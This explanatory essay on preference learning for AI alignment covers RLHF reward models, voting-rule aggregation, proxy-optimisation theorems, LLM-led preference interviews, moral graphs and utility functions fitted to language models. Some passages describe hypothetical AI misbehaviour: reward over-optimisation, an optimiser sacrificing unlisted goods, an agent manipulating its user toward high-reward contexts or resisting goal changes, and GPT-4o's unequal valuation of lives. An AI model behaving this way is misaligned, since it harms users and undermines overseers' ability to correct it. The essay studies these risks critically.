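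The instructions given to labellers affect what their choices mean. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that labellers typically judge how well an answer follows the request, or how harmless it is, rather than which answer would be best for them. Their choices are therefore closer to assessments against set criteria than to reports of what they want.

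Developers then fit a reward model, usually another language model, which gives each answer a score. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has compared. This step assumes that one number can capture everything that matters about an answer, and that all the labellers share one scale.

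If labellers have different preferences, combining their comparisons works like an election. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 60 times and C 60 times, for 120 wins. B beats A 40 times and C 100 times, for 140 wins. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most labellers rank A first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that pooling labellers in this way amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that few developers chose deliberately.

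In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If r is an answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), with the probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

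The size of the gap between two scores therefore affects what the chatbot does. Suppose that before training it was equally likely to give either of two answers, and labellers prefer the first 80% of the time. The gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or ln 4, and with β at 0.5 the trained chatbot gives the first answer 94% of the time. Carelessness can change this result even if the labellers' values stay the same. If more careless labellers picked the first answer only two thirds of the time, the gap would be ln 2 and the trained chatbot would give that answer 80% of the time.

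### What developers use in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several parts of training. In the June talk *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe how the standard recipe has changed. In 2022 and 2023, it was the sequence above. By 2024, published recipes often trained on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, and then added tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Reinforcement learning for reasoning became the main part of the recipe in 2025, and in 2026 some developers train many specialist models and merge them into one.

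It's hard to tell how much of the remaining preference data comes from people. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model in 2026 comes with all its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Many new teams skip human data and have an AI model compare the answers. The reward model then learns the AI model's priorities, which may differ from people's. In the kidney studies, for example, language models expressed much less indecision than people.

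Developers also state values in words. In constitutional AI, a model compares answers using a short list of written principles. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that training its model Claude on documents about its constitution, or on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, improved its behaviour. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. These documents contain no trade-off questions.

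### Why an incomplete utility function is risky to optimise

A utility function that leaves something out can still describe people's choices well. If most jobs in a town are half an hour away, a function of pay and holiday alone will predict which job a worker takes. But an AI agent that searches the whole country for the highest-scoring job might pick one that is three hours away for one more day of holiday. The function doesn't include travel time, so the agent will accept any amount of it.

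In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this sort of optimisation must end badly. In their model, a person cares about several goods and always wants more of each, but resources are limited and each good has a minimum level. The system maximises a proxy, a goal that includes only some of the goods.

Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every good missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a good in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state wouldn't be final.

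They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four amounts, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The following numbers satisfy these formulas if no good can fall below zero:

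| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers want. Revenue and engagement start low, so improving them is worth the loss of other goods. After the second row the system does harm, but its score keeps rising. A designer who tested it only in the early stages would conclude that the proxy was fine.

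The loss in this example is limited because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility, the achievable states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. If this holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that a missing good can fall far enough. The condition typically holds when each good's marginal utility falls towards zero relative to the resources needed to produce more of it.

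It doesn't always hold. If two goods cost the same, and each unit is always worth the same however much the person has, turning all of one into the other leaves the person no worse off. The theorem also doesn't specify how quickly the harm arrives, and a weak system may never get past the second row of the table.

One remedy is to make the system leave the goods missing from its proxy exactly as they are. Any gain in a correctly specified proxy is then a real gain. However, the system would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

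Designers can also keep changing the proxy. This still fails in the worst case, because a system could destroy much of something valuable for a tiny gain in its score before anyone could step in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system wastes nothing. The designers then choose the goods with the highest marginal utility relative to their cost, let the system improve those for a while, and choose again. In the table, they would start with revenue and engagement and stop at 5.0. This works if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its goal.

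Combining the two remedies works even better. If the designers repeatedly have the system trade the good that matters most at the margin against the one that matters least, while holding everything else fixed, the process converges to the best achievable state. But to do this, the designers need to know the marginal utility of every good, including the ones they left out of the proxy. Surveys like Benjamin and colleagues' measure marginal utilities, but only for the goods that researchers thought to include.

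RLHF has a related problem called over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's scores after the answers have stopped getting better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list it among the method's technical challenges, citing work from 2023 and 2024. They consider a badly learned reward function less dangerous in a system that performs one bounded task, because such a system has fewer ways to affect anything else.

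### Answers from one domain, actions in another

Personal agents now shop, send messages and make plans for the same user. An agent that has learned from dozens of purchases that its user will wait a week for delivery to save $10 might then book them a cheap flight with two changes to get to a funeral. The agent was right about deliveries, but how much time the user will give up to save money depends on the occasion.

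The insurance records from Alcoa suggest how far an agent can apply a person's preferences from one kind of decision to another. Employees' caution carried over fairly well between similar kinds of insurance, but hardly at all to their retirement investments. An agent could reasonably use answers about buying shoes when it buys a coat, but it should ask again before it decides how to word an apology.

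Judgements about what a model should say are at best indirect evidence of what people want it to do when it can send emails or run programs. Anthropic reports that when it trained Claude 4, nearly all of its reinforcement learning for harmlessness used chats where the model had no tools. It later added tools to these training environments.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect reward models to be reasonable guides within the context where people made the comparisons, but doubt that the models will generalise beyond it. A developer could fit a separate reward function for each context and have the agent switch between them. However, an agent that maximises its total reward would then have a reason to steer the user towards contexts where rewards are high.

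Suppose the agent typically scores 8 on shopping tasks and 3 on helping with difficult messages. These scores come from separate sets of comparisons, so the gap between them is arbitrary. But an agent that adds up its scores typically gains 5 whenever it persuades its user to shop instead of writing a difficult message. An ordinary chatbot that only answers the request it is given can't exploit this gap.

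As a remedy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the agent no preference between different sequences of contexts, an idea based on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The agent would try to shop well when shopping and write well when writing, without comparing the two. They admit that nobody knows how to build this at scale. The user would also have to decide how the agent should divide its time, since the separate answers about each context don't include that comparison.

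### Language models that interview the user

If developers ask too narrow a set of questions, a language model could ask more varied ones. A person who likes articles about tennis may follow the professional tour or want to improve their own serve. Asking them one question could show which, even if a list of articles they liked does not.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this with 388 participants and GPT-4, a model from 2023. GPT-4 interviewed each participant for up to five minutes, then used the transcript to predict their answers to new questions. There were three tasks:

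- In content recommendation, participants said whether they would like each of 16 articles.
- In moral reasoning, they judged whether stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable in 28 situations, such as when the thief was hungry or the bread had been stolen from them.
- In email validation, they said whether each of 54 email addresses was correctly formed.

The interviews used open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, or examples that GPT-4 made up for the participant to judge. For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes describing their preferences in writing. In the article task, two more groups labelled real articles, which a program chose either at random or to cover a wide range of subjects.

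Li and colleagues scored each method by the probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's real answer. When GPT-4 gave "yes" an 80% chance, the score was 0.8 if the participant said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Methods that improved the predictions sooner got more credit.

Open-ended interviews did better than all the alternatives for articles and email addresses, but in moral reasoning they only tied with participants' own written descriptions. Perhaps people can explain their views on stealing bread as well in a paragraph as in an interview. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference, since each method had only 20 to 30 participants per task. The email task measured what people believed about a technical standard, so its result isn't evidence about values.

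Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. An interviewer might change people's minds, so Li and colleagues compared the test answers of participants who had talked to GPT-4 with those of participants who hadn't. A similar share of each group said yes to each question. This suggests that the interviews didn't shift answers much on average, though individual shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

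An interview can also be designed to make people think harder. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes a system in which users watch a simulated agent gather apples on a small grid where each agent owns an orchard. They say whether it behaves respectfully and why. A language model guesses what their judgement depends on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests other things to consider, such as whether it picks up litter. Users can then revise their answers.

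The system turns its conversation with a person into a reward model for that person. Across two studies with 30 participants in total, one about respect and one about self-driving cars, it predicted people's judgements significantly better than simpler systems. People's definitions varied widely, so a single reward model pooled from all of them would have described few of them well. It's less clear whether someone who starts to care about litter after the system mentions it already held that value or got it from the system.

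### Values stated in words

Klingefjord and colleagues drop the trade-off questions. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that aren't merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it's open and quiet enough for conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects what they care about in the friendship.

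"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" describes a method in which GPT-4 interviews people about how a chatbot should answer a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone replies with a slogan, GPT-4 asks about choices they have made and what they paid attention to when making them. It then writes a "values card", which the person can edit. One card about honesty might direct the chatbot's attention to doubts about its own claims, and another to ways the listener could misunderstand it. A survey that asked only about "honesty" would record both as the same value.

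To combine the cards, GPT-4 writes short stories about a person who moves from one value to another. Participants say whether the person became wiser. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second for that context, and they call the resulting network a moral graph. They rank the cards with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so an arrow from a highly ranked card counts for more than one from a low-ranked card.

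The trial involved 500 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. Interviews produced a card for 97% of them, including some who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was in a fair position.

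The trial also tested whether values carry over between situations. Participants saw cards written for their own scenario mixed with cards from two others, about parenting and a riot, and picked the ones they thought would be wise to apply. They picked 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the rest. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalise, but the result would be the same if the cards were so agreeable that they seemed to suit almost any situation.

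The judgements of wisdom have a similar weakness. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases could affect the result. It would be useful to show other participants the opposite case, as with Slovic and Tversky's arguments about Allais's questions.

Written descriptions of values also leave out amounts. An assistant can learn from a card to respect a user's independence and look after their safety, but not how much risk to accept for how much independence. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that wiser cards will explain how to balance such concerns. They also suggest training a chatbot by having people or models rate how well each answer fits the highest-ranked card. This would reintroduce a numerical score and the risks of optimising it.

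### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences, even if it could measure them perfectly. Knowing that someone prefers one option to another doesn't reveal why. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that records only their preferences has little basis for predicting what they would want in a new situation.

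They also deny that values always fit on one scale. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad would be enough to make them move, but often it wouldn't be. A utility function, however, has to rank one option above the other or assign them equal value.

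When someone's preferences change because they have learned something, an assistant can follow the better-informed view. But preferences can also change because a person takes up a new way of life or adapts to bad circumstances, and then the new preferences aren't better informed than the old ones. An assistant that only maximises the satisfaction of preferences could do so by changing what the person wants.

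Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the use of scores in narrow contexts, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade quality against cost. For a general assistant, they propose a standard of good assistance that the people affected would negotiate. A good assistant would be unsure what its user values, help with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, let the user's values develop, and refuse to harm others. It would still learn each user's preferences, but would treat them as information about how to help.

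Defenders of preferences can accept much of this criticism. They could aim for what a person would want if they were informed and had thought it over, rather than use the person's first answer. Their utility functions can cover whole lives, so that keeping a promise counts, and can include concern for other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss all these extensions and call them partial solutions.

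The best argument for using preferences is that an agent can't avoid trade-offs. If it books a flight, it must choose between a cheaper ticket and a shorter journey, and its choice implies a limit on what the time saved was worth. The user can check and correct this exchange rate if it's explicit, but may never discover it if it's hidden inside a general idea of good assistance. Somebody also has to decide what good assistance means, and people who disagree will have to say which standard they prefer. An assistant that serves deeper values instead of stated wishes might also overrule its user, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want it to respect the user's autonomy.

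There's also a formal argument, based on a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that everyone has the same beliefs, and that people's preferences and the AI system's all satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. If the system prefers one option to another whenever every person does, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. But many people violate the axioms, and the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be.

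In an ordinary purchase, those who want an agent to follow the user's preferences and those who want it to follow the ideal of a good assistant would both have it ask about price and quality and act on the answer. They disagree more when a user's request conflicts with the user's own values, or when those values are changing. Preferences then don't settle which of the user's wishes to follow. The ideal of a good assistant doesn't settle this precisely either, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the details for society to work out.

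### Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers have also asked language models themselves to make trade-offs. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving $5,000 and physicists discovering a new particle. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices, using normally distributed errors whose size could differ between outcomes.

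The utility function fitted the preferences of larger, more capable models better. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

The researchers also estimated exchange rates between lives. For each country they fitted a curve of the form

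u(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives, then worked out which numbers had equal utility. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. The model might deny any such preference if asked outright, so here too the answer depends on the form of the question.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that one ordering is often not enough to predict a language model's preferences. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of items in sets of 50, using different wordings and presenting each pair in both orders. In dilemmas from the Moral Machine, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

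Chawla and colleagues instead assume that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one of them, picked at random, for each answer. In most cases this predicted choices between new pairs as well as or better than a single Bradley-Terry ranking. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and for a factual task about radioactive half-lives. They didn't compare their method with Mazeika and colleagues' more flexible function. That function can explain some of the same irregularities by giving certain items noisier utilities, but it can't explain a cycle in which each option usually beats the next.

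Having several rankings does not necessarily mean that a model has several sets of values. When one model compared the populations of American cities, some of its rankings put Denver third and another put it 41st, because the model was confused about Denver. The number of rankings also varied by subject. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking each for moral dilemmas, city populations and half-lives, but about three for jokes.

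Neither paper shows that a person has a single utility function. Language models learn from text by millions of authors and from the judgements of many labellers, and a group can be more or less consistent than its members. If a thousand people share the same values but make independent mistakes, their majority choices will be far more consistent than any one person's. But if three consistent people rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, their votes will form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

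Chawla and colleagues also analysed human answers to the Moral Machine and found three rankings. The most common, with a weight of 59%, protected children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, protected doctors and executives, and the third had no clear interpretation. Because the data pool many people's answers, the same result could come from three groups that each follow one ranking consistently, or from everyone switching between all three.
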